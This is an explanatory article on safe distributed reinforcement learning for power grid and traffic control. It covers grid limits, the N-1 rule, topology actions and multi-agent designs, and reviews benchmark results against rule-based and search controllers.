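# Safe distributed reinforcement learning for power grids and transport networks

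## How these networks are controlled, and what learned controllers would change

Power grids, motorways, city streets, railways and airspace are all networks with limited capacity, and somebody or something has to decide from moment to moment how current or traffic uses them. People in control rooms take many of these decisions. Relays, signal controllers and optimisation programs take most of the others, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Reinforcement learning is another way to obtain such rules: a computer program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. In distributed reinforcement learning several such programs, or agents, each control one part of the same network. (The phrase can also mean training a single agent on many computers, which is a different subject.)

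In AI4REALNET, a European research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, grid operators, railways and an air traffic service work with universities on AI for operating their networks. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists three arrangements the project studies: full human control, humans and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI.

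### The grid control room

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage between power stations, cities and neighbouring countries. The company that runs it, the transmission system operator, has to keep line loading, voltage and frequency within limits.

Line loading is the current on a line divided by the maximum it may carry. Current heats the conductor, which expands and sags. If an overload lasts too long, a relay disconnects the line. Most lines can carry somewhat more than their permanent maximum for a short time, so the limit depends on both current and duration.

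Voltage must stay within a permitted band at every connection point. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU rulebook for running transmission grids, sets the band for Continental Europe between 300 and 400 kilovolts at 0.90 to 1.05 times the reference voltage. Operators keep voltage within the band by changing transformer settings, using capacitors and reactors, and asking generators to adjust.

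Frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe, reflects the balance between generation and demand. When generation falls short, the spinning machines slow down and the frequency drops. The standard range in Continental Europe is plus or minus 0.05 hertz. Frequency is practically the same across the interconnected area, so a generator can measure it at its own terminals and respond without any message from elsewhere. Loading and voltage differ from place to place, and an overloaded line cannot be handled this way because the cause may be several substations away.

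European operators must keep the grid within its limits and also obey the N-1 rule, which requires the remaining elements to stay within their limits after the loss of any single element. Engineers call such a loss a contingency, and each operator keeps a list of contingencies to simulate. The list also includes some simultaneous failures with a common cause.

Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 400. (Line limits are given here in megawatts instead of current, which is reasonable while the voltage is steady.) Each line carries 300 megawatts, a loading of 0.75. If one fails, the other two must carry 450 each, a loading of 1.125. The grid still satisfies the rule if the lines can tolerate this overload for a while and the operator has a remedy ready that will work in time. Otherwise, the operator must act before a failure, for instance by having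 a power station in the city produce 100 megawatts more. Imports then fall to 800 megawatts, so if one line failed, the other two would carry 400 each.

A grid that is within its limits but has no sufficient remedy for some listed contingency is in the alert state. An actual violation puts it in the emergency state. Operators must run the contingency analysis behind this classification at least every 15 minutes. Anyone encoding the rule in a controller needs to know its exceptions. Under the European Commission's regulation, an operator need not comply during switching sequences, while preparing and activating a remedial action, or, unless the member state decides otherwise, where the consequences would stay local to its own area.

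*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) lists four ways an operator can respond to an overload: changing the network topology, redispatching generators (raising output in one place and lowering it in another), curtailing renewable production, and storing energy. Operators can also cut load, but they hope to avoid it.

Topology actions need some explanation, because much of the research on learned grid control concerns them. An operator cannot send power down a chosen line in the way a dispatcher sends a train down a chosen track. Power divides among parallel paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, roughly their resistance to alternating current. Say a power station sends 600 megawatts to a town over paths A and B, each with room for 350, and A has half the impedance of B. Then A carries 400 and B carries 200, and A is overloaded although the two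 together have room to spare. If the operator splits a substation on path A, so that the power there takes a longer way round, A's impedance might double. Each path would then carry 300 megawatts, and no power station would have changed its output. (The example ignores the N-1 rule, which these two paths would fail with or without the switching.)

The attraction of topology control is its low cost. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that adjusting generation or load often requires substantial payments, while topology control uses remotely controllable circuit breakers that the grid already has, many of which can operate tens of thousands of times. They also stress that a topology change can influence flows across the whole network, whereas a change in generation or load acts more locally. This wider effect is useful but also dangerous, because a switching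 action that relieves one overload may create another far away or remove a path that the grid would have needed after the next failure. The European rules accordingly direct operators to consider the risk that a topology change itself fails or causes a short circuit.

Engineers in control rooms mostly search for such remedies by hand. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe how engineers use experience to find options and check each in a simulation, with little help from automated assistants. Each option has a "last time to decide", the researchers' term for the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line can bear its overload for ten minutes, the operator has three minutes to choose redispatch that takes seven minutes, or nine minutes to choose a switching action that takes one. The longer the operator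 takes to decide, the fewer remedies remain usable.

### Roads, railways and airspace

A traffic signal runs a repeating cycle and divides the green time among the movements at a junction. Engineers choose the length of the cycle, each movement's share of it, and the offset between the cycles at neighbouring junctions, which can be set so that a platoon of cars meets a series of greens. Simple installations run a fixed timetable. Others extend a green when detectors in the road register vehicles and end it when they register a gap. In both cases, the signal controller enforces minimum green and clearance times and prevents conflicting movements from having a green at the same time.

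Variable speed limits do a similar job on motorways. Detectors measure speed, flow and the share of time a vehicle is over the sensor. When these readings cross a threshold, the system lowers the limit on the signs upstream, so drivers approach a queue more slowly and fewer brake hard. The operator influences the traffic only through drivers, who may not comply.

Railways keep safety separate from dispatching. The interlocking, a fixed logic in the signalling equipment, keeps a signal at stop unless the switches on the route are locked in position and no conflicting route is set. When the timetable breaks down, dispatchers decide within these limits which train goes first, on which track, at what speed and to which platform. The Swiss Federal Railways run more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and the German network handles over 40,000 train journeys a day, according to *Position paper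 on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024). Rescheduling is still mainly manual and done region by region, and a local decision can spread delay well beyond its own region.

Each air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart within a sector, which is a block of airspace. Supervisors decide when to split a busy sector between two controllers or merge two quiet ones. They can prepare for a known military exercise an hour or two ahead, but they have only minutes to respond when a controller suddenly falls ill.

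A learned controller's mistakes are less dangerous on a railway than on the grid because of the interlocking. If the interlocking is sound, a bad dispatching agent can severely disrupt the timetable, but it cannot set two trains on conflicting routes. Grid relays give weaker protection. A relay protects a line by disconnecting it, but the current then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Relays therefore protect equipment directly and customers only indirectly.

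### How fast each decision must come

In the table below, the frequency and contingency figures follow the European Commission's regulation for Continental Europe, and the railway and airspace horizons follow Mussi and colleagues' paper on human-AI interaction. The other entries are typical orders of magnitude.

| Time available | Decision | What makes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Disconnect a short-circuited line | Protection relays with fixed settings |
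| Up to 30 seconds | Stop a fall or rise in grid frequency | Automatic response of generators and other reserves |
| Seconds | Allow a train onto a route | Railway interlocking |
| Seconds | Extend or end a green light | Fixed timetable or detector rules |
| About a minute | Change a motorway speed limit | Threshold rules, with operators able to override |
| Up to 15 minutes | Bring frequency back to normal | Automatic control and operators calling on reserves |
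| Minutes | Relieve an overloaded line | Operators using simulation; contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes |
| Minutes to a few hours | Reorder or reroute trains | Dispatchers with software support |
| Minutes to two hours | Split or merge airspace sectors | Air traffic supervisors |
| Hours to a day ahead | Schedule generators and planned outages | Optimisation programs and planners |

AI4REALNET's use cases (grid congestion, train rescheduling and airspace management) belong to the slower rows, where people now make the decisions and there is usually time to simulate an action before carrying it out. A relay has to act too quickly for that, and its fixed rule works well.

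### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

At each time step $t$ the network is in a state $s_t$: for a grid, every breaker position, flow, voltage and generator output. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may be the whole state but is usually part of it, and chooses an action $a_t$. The network moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, a number that expresses how good the step was. The policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

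$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step every five minutes, a reward eight hours away counts for about 38 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward two days away for about 0.3 per cent. For tasks with a fixed end, such as running a grid for a simulated week, researchers often set $\gamma$ to 1 and add up the rewards from every step.

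An agent that observes only part of the state generally does better with memory. For example, it may have to wait before switching a breaker that opened a minute ago, but the current reading doesn't show when the breaker opened. The policy may therefore depend on the history $h_t$ of past observations and actions. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that policies using only the latest observation are simpler but can be arbitrarily worse.

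With several agents the standard model has the forbidding name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. There are $n$ agents. Agent $i$ has its own observations, its own history $h_i$ and its own policy $\pi_i$, and at each step all agents act at once. The network responds to the joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and the team receives one shared reward. Given the histories, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual ones:

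$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid h_1, \dots, h_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

The product means that a deployed agent's choice does not depend on what any other agent is choosing or observing at that moment. The shared reward is also an assumption. Two neighbouring grid companies with separate budgets do not share a reward, and the model for that case is a Markov game, in which each agent has its own reward.

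The argument for dividing control is that each agent has fewer choices. Ten substations with 20 configurations each have $20^{10}$ joint configurations, about ten trillion. A single central agent has to choose among all of them, while ten local agents choose among 20 each. But the local agents have to coordinate, so the underlying problem does not become easier. For tasks of fixed length, Amato reports that finding the best policy takes time polynomial in the size of the system if one controller observes everything, but in the worst case essentially doubly exponential time if several agents act on partial observations. Practical methods aim for good policies, with no guarantee that they are the best.

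The usual compromise is to train with shared information and then act locally. Suppose two agents at neighbouring substations observe the same overloaded line. Either can relieve it by switching, but if both switch, another line overloads. If the agents learn separately, each treating the other as part of the environment, they get inconsistent feedback because the same action is sometimes good and sometimes bad. During training in a simulator, the designer can add a critic, a second neural network that receives information from both agents, and often the full state, and estimates the team's future reward. The critic can learn that one switch is good and two are bad. The training algorithm uses its estimates to adjust both policies until, if training succeeds, one agent switches in this situation and the other holds. The designer removes the critic after training, and in operation each agent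 acts on its own history and does not need to communicate with the others.

Another family of methods learns a value for each agent's own actions and combines these into a value for the team. The simplest version adds them up, which assumes that an agent's action changes the team's value by the same amount whatever the other agents do. A sum therefore cannot represent the two substations' values if no switching is worth 0, one switch 1 and two switches −2. In that case, switching adds 1 to the team's value if the neighbour holds and subtracts 3 if the neighbour switches.

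Acting locally also has a drawback. Each agent learns a policy that suits how the others behaved during training. If the operator later retrains one agent or adds a line, the others keep using the policies they learned before the change.

### Why operators are interested

Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and grids run closer to their limits than they used to. Railways face similar pressure. The Swiss Federal Railways, for example, plan to raise capacity by 30 per cent by 2040. Operators also have more to control. Han and colleagues expect better communications, power electronics and circuit breakers to make frequent topology changes practical, and batteries add decisions whose effects last for hours.

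The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations of actions. Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, has more than 65,000 discrete actions and some 200 continuous ones, according to a position paper by Mussi and colleagues. There are over 200 trillion possible sequences of three discrete actions. Optimal power flow, the conventional optimisation method for grids, may take too long when it has to combine redispatch with switching. A trained policy chooses an action in milliseconds, with one pass through a neural network, because the search was done during training.

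The number of possible actions is a good reason to do the work in advance, but reinforcement learning faces the same combinations during training. According to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), naive versions have severe trouble exploring so many actions, and many practical systems shorten the list before or during learning. Search can also work from a shortlist. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* builds one using libraries of topologies, sensitivity calculations and convex optimisation, then simulates the candidates and ranks them. A learned policy should be compared with a competent shortlist method of this kind rather than with exhaustive search.

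### Why a high average reward is not evidence of safety

Researchers commonly report a policy's average reward over many test scenarios, which is natural because training maximises an average. But an average can hide the very event an operator fears.

A policy that occasionally causes a blackout can still have a higher average score than one that never does. For example, suppose policy A earns 100 points every day. Policy B runs the lines a little harder and earns 102 points on 9,999 days out of 10,000, but on the remaining day it causes a blackout and loses 10,000 points. B still scores higher, with an average of about 101. A test may well miss the blackout altogether. Over 1,000 independent days, the chance of seeing no blackout is about 90 per cent, and in that case B's measured average would be 102.

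A penalty above roughly 19,900 points would make A score higher than B, but the designer can't know that this is enough without knowing how often B fails, which is uncertain. A controller also can't learn from a penalty for an event that never occurs in training. Where damage builds up slowly, discounting weakens the penalty further. At the rate in the earlier example, a blackout two days after the mistake that caused it loses 99.7 per cent of its weight.

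More basically, a reward that adds up overloads, curtailed wind power and generator costs lets a policy make up for overloads by saving on the other two, but operating limits don't allow that trade. In the city with three lines, each remaining line would have to carry 450 megawatts after a failure, however cheaply and uneventfully the grid had run over the past year.

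## Dividing control of a power grid among learning agents

A substation connects lines, generators and loads by attaching them to long conductors called busbars. If there are two busbars, an operator can attach each element to either one, so a substation with $N$ elements has up to $2^N$ configurations. The substation is a single electrical node when all its elements are on the same busbar, and splits into two nodes when they are spread over both.

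Many of these configurations are duplicates or useless. Swapping the two busbars gives the same circuit, which halves the count. A busbar that holds loads or generators but no line has no connection to the rest of the grid, so van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, leave those configurations out as well. If $M$ of the $N$ elements are something other than lines, the number left is

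$$2^{N-1} - (2^{M} - 1).$$

A substation with four lines, one generator and one load has 64 possible configurations. Removing duplicates leaves 32, and removing the three that isolate the generator, the load or both leaves 29. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter filter that requires at least two lines on every busbar in use, which leaves 13. This ensures that the loss of one line cannot cut off a busbar, but not that the remaining lines can carry the current, so the filter is much weaker than the N-1 rule.

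| Elements | Of which lines | All configurations | Distinct and connected | At least two lines per busbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 64 | 29 | 13 |
| 10 | 7 | 1,024 | 505 | 449 |
| 17 | 13 | 131,072 | 65,521 | 65,313 |

Some test grids have substations as large as the one in the last row. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid of 36 substations with 66,918 topology actions, more than 97.9 per cent of which belong to a single substation. The size of the largest substation affects the number of actions more than the number of substations does. This explains why the survey's figures jump from 178 actions on a grid of 14 substations to 66,810 on the grid of 36, then rise only to about 73,000 on a grid of 118.

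These figures count single actions, because Grid2Op by default lets a controller reconfigure only one substation per step. Over several steps, a controller can reach any combination of substation configurations, so the numbers multiply. De Mol and colleagues count about 390 billion possible topologies for the 14-substation grid, or about 330,000 under their stricter filter.

### Why one agent for the whole grid does not scale

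A single agent on the grid of 36 substations would have to learn the value of about 67,000 actions in every kind of situation. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio et al., 2025) reports about 0.11 seconds per simulated step on a grid of 14 substations. At that speed, trying each action once from a single starting state would take about two hours, and training needs many starting states. An agent that picked actions at random would also act at the largest substation 98% of the time and learn almost nothing about the other 35.

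In practice, single agents use only a shortlist of the possible actions. One competition team simulated every action in many overload situations and kept the 208 that helped most often. Van der Sar and colleagues report that another agent, with only nine actions on the grid of 14 substations, survived 82 per cent of a 28-day scenario on average. So a shortlist already solves much of the problem that dividing the grid is supposed to solve. But engineers must run many simulations to rebuild the shortlist whenever the grid changes, and it may lack the action needed in an unusual situation.

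### Four ways to divide the work

The obvious division gives each substation its own agent, because every reconfiguration belongs to exactly one substation. This avoids multiplying the substations' action counts together, but the agent for a very large substation still has too many actions. On the 36-substation grid, one agent would have about 65,500 actions, while the other 35 would have about 1,400 in total. The number of agents also grows with the grid.

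Fabrizio and colleagues instead make each agent responsible for one power line, because the operating limits most at risk are those of lines. The drawback is that several lines meet at each substation, so the same busbars matter to several agents.

A third option is to assign one agent to each region. Control rooms already divide grids this way, and operators usually redraw the zones once a year, according to *State and Action Factorization in Power Grids* (Losapio, Beretta and colleagues, 2024). A region can contain a few substations or just one. Larger regions need fewer agents and less coordination, but each agent then has to handle more of the combinations that the division was meant to avoid.

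Losapio and colleagues' own proposal is to find the groups from data. They let a random policy act in the simulator and record, for every step, the state, the action and the next state. They then estimate how much each current quantity $X$ (a line loading or a switching action) reveals about each later quantity $S'$. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;S') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,s')}{p(x)\,p(s')}\right],$$

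which is zero if the two are independent and grows as either becomes more useful for predicting the other. Values above a threshold count as links. Finally, the program reorders the table of links so that they gather in blocks, and each block defines what one agent would observe and control.

On artificial data with a known division (five state variables, three actions, 100,000 samples), the method recovered the correct groups, with one wrong link in 40. On the 14-substation grid, it found two groups that resemble the zones experts had drawn. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the grid has no known correct division, the researchers tuned the threshold to get clear blocks, and they did not train agents on the result. They also collected the data for each substation separately, so the data cannot reveal pairs of switching actions that are harmful only in combination.

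All four divisions leave open what each agent observes. An agent that controls one substation but observes the whole grid has few actions, but its neural network must still handle every combination of conditions elsewhere. De Mol and colleagues, whose regional agents work this way, expect the data needed to train each agent to grow exponentially with the number of regions. They suggest showing each agent only its own neighbourhood. Whether that is safe depends on how far an action's effects reach.

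### Effects at a distance

Engineers describe the effect of losing a line with line outage distribution factors. The factor $D_{lk}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $l$ when $k$ disconnects. If the flows before the outage are $F_l$ and $F_k$, the new flow on $l$ is approximately

$$F_l' = F_l + D_{lk} F_k.$$

For the three identical lines into a city, each factor is 0.5, so when one line is lost, the flow on each remaining line rises from 300 megawatts to 300 + 0.5 × 300 = 450 megawatts. In a meshed grid, the factors are usually largest near the lost line, but they may not fall to zero farther away.

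The factors can be represented as an influence graph, in which each point is a line and an arrow runs from $k$ to $l$ if losing line $k$ strongly affects line $l$. A clustering program then looks for groups with many strong arrows inside them and few between them. The survey describes an earlier study that divided a grid this way and gave each area an optimisation-based controller, with promising results compared with a single central controller.

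Because the clustering ignores weak arrows, an agent can overload a line in another group. Suppose the program drops every factor below 0.1, and an agent opens a line carrying 800 megawatts. A line in another group, with a factor of 0.05, picks up 40 megawatts. If that line had room for only 30, it is now overloaded, and the agent neither observes it nor controls anything near it. Lowering the threshold would catch this case, but on a well-connected grid a low enough threshold joins everything into one group again.

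The factors also hold for only one topology. When an agent splits a substation, it changes the factors and therefore the groups on which its area was based. Losapio and colleagues' method assumes that the grid consists of independent subproblems, so that the probability of the whole grid's next state is the product of the probabilities for its parts. No connected grid satisfies this exactly, so any division is an approximation, and the interactions it leaves out still have to be handled.

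### Twenty line agents and a manager

Fabrizio and colleagues leave the interactions to a shared neural network and a manager. Their test grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, six generators and 11 loads. Each line has an agent, and when the grid is in danger the system chooses an action as follows:

1. The manager, which is itself a learned agent, receives the flow and thermal limit of every line along with the current topology, and picks one line agent to act.
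2. A program converts the grid into a graph in which each power line is a point, and two points are neighbours if their lines meet at a substation. The description of each line covers both busbars at both of its ends, so it includes equipment that the line could connect to but currently does not.
3. A graph neural network, which all the agents share, combines each line's description with those of its neighbours. The chosen agent receives only the output for its own line.
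4. The chosen agent estimates the value of each of its actions and takes the best. A one-step simulation first removes poor candidates.

The agents learn by Q-learning. For each observation $o$ and action $a$, a network estimates $Q(o,a)$, the discounted reward to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The target depends on the network's own estimates, so errors can compound. To limit this, the target is usually computed with a second copy of the network that changes only slowly. The 20 line agents, the manager and the graph network each have a copy, which makes 44 networks in all. When the researchers synchronised the copies too often, the training error grew exponentially.

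Training 21 agents from scratch would be slow, because a line agent can't learn much while the manager calls on it at the wrong moments, and the manager can't learn much while the line agents choose badly. The researchers therefore pre-trained both levels on demonstrations by the Expert agent, an older program that finds remedies by simulation. The network first learns to assign the demonstrated action a higher value than the alternatives by some margin, then continues learning by trial and error. The researchers also added a shaping term to the reward, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ scores how promising a state is, so that the agent is rewarded immediately for moving the grid into a better state. Over a long run the terms largely cancel, so the shaping does not change which policy is best.

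The measure of success was survival time, the number of five-minute steps before a blackout, up to 8,064 (28 days). Fabrizio and colleagues tested the complete system and versions with one part removed:

| System | Validation (steps) | Test (steps) | Test (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action at all | 998 | 647 | 2.2 |
| Without the graph network | 1,206 | 785 | 2.7 |
| Without demonstrations | 1,985 | 1,878 | 6.5 |
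| Without reward shaping | 5,667 | 5,324 | 18.5 |
| Complete system | 5,452 | 6,114 | 21.2 |

Without the graph network, the agents do little better than no control. An agent that observes only its own line can detect an overload but cannot tell where else the current could go. The demonstrations matter nearly as much, at least given the limited training time. Reward shaping lowered the validation result but raised the test result, so its effect is unclear.

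The main baseline, which takes no action, is weak, though stronger than it sounds because the grid starts in a configuration designed to be stable. Each set had only ten episodes, and the researchers reported averages without any measure of spread. They compared the system's speed with that of the Expert agent it learned to imitate (0.19 seconds per decision against 2.56), but they gave no survival time for the Expert, so we can't tell whether the system performs better or worse than the Expert.

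The design is also only partly distributed, despite its 20 agents. The line agents act on local information, but the manager needs data from every line, which the researchers say limits scaling. For larger grids, they propose several managers, each responsible for a region.

### Regional agents that propose and a coordinator that chooses

In Fabrizio and colleagues' design, the manager picks an agent before that agent has chosen an action. De Mol and colleagues argue that such a manager has to predict the agent's action, and so has to solve the whole problem itself. In their design, whenever any line's loading reaches 0.95, every regional agent first proposes a reconfiguration of its own region, and then a coordinator that observes the whole grid picks one of the proposals.

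The researchers tried this with different parts. A regional agent was either a learned policy or a greedy search, which simulates every permitted action one step ahead and takes the one with the lowest maximum line loading. The coordinator was either learned or a fixed rule, such as calling first on the substations with the worst overloads. They used the same grid of 14 substations, once without outages and once with an opponent, a program that disconnects one of four chosen lines for four hours at a time. Survival times are again out of 8,064 steps:

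| Who proposes | Who chooses | No outages | With outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | – | 1,528 | 350 |
| One learned agent for the whole grid | – | 6,744 | 517 |
| One greedy search over the whole grid | – | 7,717 | 622 |
| Learned regional agents | Fixed rule | 1,534 | not tested |
| Greedy regional agents | Fixed rule | 6,842 | 594 |
| Learned regional agents | Learned coordinator | 7,511 | 1,122 |
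| Greedy regional agents | Learned coordinator | 7,854 | 924 |

Dividing the grid did not help by itself. Learned regional agents under a fixed rule lasted six steps longer than no control, but far less long than a single learned agent. With a learned coordinator, the same kind of regional agent beat the single agent. De Mol and colleagues conclude that long-term planning matters most in the coordinator. This fits the good results of greedy proposals, where the regional searches look only one step ahead but the coordinator can learn which proposals lead to trouble later.

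Without outages, the best divided system leads plain greedy search by only 137 steps, while the standard deviation across scenarios is about 1,000. The lead is larger with outages, but an average of 1,122 steps is less than four days out of 28. The grid also loses only one line at a time, which is the event the N-1 rule covers. The figures for learned systems come from the best training run of each kind. For greedy agents with a learned coordinator, only two of ten training runs with outages finished.

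The 7,854 steps here and Fabrizio and colleagues' 6,114 are not directly comparable, even though the grid is the same. An agent that took no action lasted 1,528 steps in one study and 647 in the other, so the episodes or the surrounding rules must have differed. Neither study went beyond 14 substations, where 178 actions are few enough for a single agent or an exhaustive search, so the case for dividing control depends on much larger grids.

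### Solar inverters that control voltage

Voltage control in distribution networks, the lower-voltage networks that deliver power to homes and businesses, suits distributed agents better. A solar installation feeds the network through an inverter, which converts direct current to alternating current and can also supply or absorb reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth within each cycle and delivers no net energy, but it affects voltage. For an inverter at the end of a feeder (a line that serves a string of customers), the voltage is roughly

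$$V \approx V_0 + R P + X Q,$$

where $V_0$ is the voltage at the start of the feeder, $P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power that the inverter feeds in, and $R$ and $X$ are the feeder's resistance and reactance. All are fractions of a reference value.

Suppose $V_0 = 1.02$, $R = 0.06$ and $X = 0.04$, and the upper limit is 1.05. On a sunny afternoon the inverter feeds in $P = 0.9$, which raises the voltage to 1.074. If it absorbs reactive power of 0.6, so that $Q = -0.6$, the voltage falls to 1.05. An inverter with a rating of 1.1 can barely do this, because its limit is $\sqrt{1.1^2 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.63$. It has the least reactive power to spare when the sun is strongest, which is also when the most is needed. Inverters elsewhere on the feeder can help, but this requires coordination.

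Each inverter is an agent that observes the voltage, demand and solar output at its own connection, sometimes with measurements from the surrounding zone. Its action is one number, the reactive power to supply or absorb. The shared reward penalizes voltages away from the reference value. It also penalizes energy lost in the network, because reactive power increases the current. The agents have no explosion of configurations to search, and they can all act at once without a manager. But their actions add up. If every inverter on a feeder reacts strongly to the same high voltage, together they may push it too low and then all reverse, so agents of this kind need stability conditions.

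In 2021, Wang and colleagues introduced a common open-source benchmark for the field in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*. It has three networks, with 33, 141 and 322 connection points and 6, 22 and 38 agents respectively. It uses the model from the previous section, in which agents with partial observations share a reward. One of its main measures is the percentage of time steps at which every voltage is within limits. A score of 99 per cent still allows about 14 minutes of violations a day.

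Droop control and optimal power flow are the conventional benchmarks for learned agents that control inverters. Droop control uses a fixed curve to set each inverter's reactive power according to the local voltage. It needs no communication, but it cannot account for what the other inverters could do. Optimal power flow calculates the best settings for all inverters together, but it needs an accurate network model and up-to-date measurements, which many distribution companies lack. Learned agents are useful if they come close to the results of optimal power flow while using little more information than droop control. Testing this requires a comparison with both methods, not just with inverters that do not adjust their reactive power.

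### Learned agents against rules and search

Lehna and colleagues made the fairest early comparison for the transmission grid. They took a competition entry that contained both a rule-based agent and a learned one, and improved the rules in two ways. The agent prioritized actions that would keep loadings low even if a line failed, and it restored the grid's original topology whenever the highest loading fell below 0.8. They ran 24 scenarios with 30 random seeds on the 36-substation grid. The competition's score is 0 for taking no action and 80 for completing every scenario.

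Adding two simple rules raised the rule-based agent's score from 38.4 to 48.9. The learned agent scored 49.1, a difference well within chance (p = 0.85). It decided faster, but it had started by imitating the rule-based agent and used the same fixed rules for reconnecting lines and restoring the topology, so it was not purely learned. The competition team's own learned agent, which had beaten the team's rules in 2020, performed poorly on every seed when Lehna and colleagues ran it on a newer version of Grid2Op.

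The competition results support the same conclusion. In 2022 the winner combined a learned search with optimisation, but the second and third-placed entries used no learning. The second-placed entry combined a search through 314 topology actions with convex optimisation, and the third combined a search through 1,000 line-switching actions with redispatch. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning and could not get better results from it.

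Newer work has mostly improved the balance between quality and speed. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) trains one network to predict the highest line loading after each action. The agent considers only the actions with the lowest predicted loading, and combines the prediction with its own learned preference. On the 36-substation grid, it earned 94.6 per cent of the reward of exhaustive greedy search and ran about 200 times faster.

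On the 118-bus grid, with an opponent attacking up to three lines at once, Dogoulis and Cordy's agent survived an average of 435 of 2,017 steps, against 113 for a standard learned agent. The LJN agent, adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition, lasted longest, but it still blacked out after an average of 718 steps, or two and a half days. The survey lists LJN as a combination of imitation, reinforcement learning and optimisation, so it is not purely rule-based. It may also have had an advantage, because the benchmark permits several simultaneous actions and Dogoulis and Cordy restricted their agent to one. There were only five test weeks, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

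Speed is therefore the most reliable advantage of learned agents so far, but its value depends on the task. The Expert agent takes 2.56 seconds, which is fast enough on a grid where decisions come every five minutes. Speed matters more when the operator wants each candidate action checked against the N-1 rule. With 208 candidates and 59 lines that might fail, there are 12,272 cases to simulate. At 0.11 seconds each, a single processor would need about 22 minutes. If a learned agent could reduce the list to ten good candidates, the check would take about a minute.

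## Dividing control of road traffic, trains and aircraft among learning agents

Traffic signals are easier to divide among agents than a power grid because each junction has only a few phases (sets of movements that can safely have a green light at the same time), and a signal change affects other junctions no faster than traffic can reach them. A platoon of cars at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds to reach a junction 300 metres away, whereas current shifts across a power grid at once when a line trips.

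Researchers usually assign one agent to each junction. The agent observes the queues and the state of the signal, and chooses the next green phase. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) uses a simulated grid of nine junctions, in which each agent receives 79 numbers. Of these, 64 describe nearby traffic, and the other 15 give the current phase, the time since it changed and whether the signal is between phases, for the agent's own junction and its four neighbours. The agent chooses among eight phases, and its reward depends on the vehicles on its junction's incoming roads.

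A traffic-signal agent cannot always switch to any phase it chooses. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter, 2025) reproduces the rules of American field controllers, which enforce clearance times and minimum greens and also restrict which phase may follow which. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) imposed such sequence rules on agents trained without them, and several of the settings ruled out about 43 per cent of the phase changes. An agent that has learned to rely on a forbidden change stays in its current phase.

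### Pressure at one junction

An agent whose reward counts only its own queues has a reason to send vehicles into a road that is already full. Pressure corrects for this by subtracting the queue ahead from the queue behind. Let $x(l,m)$ be the number of vehicles on road $l$ waiting to enter road $m$, and let $r(m,p)$ be the share of drivers on road $m$ who continue to road $p$. The weight of the movement from $l$ to $m$ is

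$$w(l,m) = x(l,m) - \sum_{p} r(m,p)\,x(m,p).$$

The pressure of a phase is the sum of its movements' weights, each multiplied by the number of vehicles the movement can discharge in one time step.

Suppose 14 northbound vehicles are waiting at a junction. On the road ahead of them, 12 vehicles are waiting to go straight on at the next junction, eight to turn left and four to turn right. Half the drivers go straight on and a quarter turn each way, so the average queue ahead is 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 9, and the weight is 14 − 9 = 5. The same calculation for the other directions might give:

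| Movement | Queue at the junction | Average queue ahead | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Southbound | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Eastbound | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Westbound | 6 | 1 | 5 |

If each movement can discharge six vehicles in a 12-second step, the north–south phase has a pressure of (5 + 3) × 6 = 48 and the east–west phase has (7 + 5) × 6 = 72. The max-pressure rule gives green to the phase with the highest pressure, so east–west gets it, although 24 vehicles are waiting north–south and only 15 east–west. On a green light, the northbound vehicles would mostly have joined the back of another queue.

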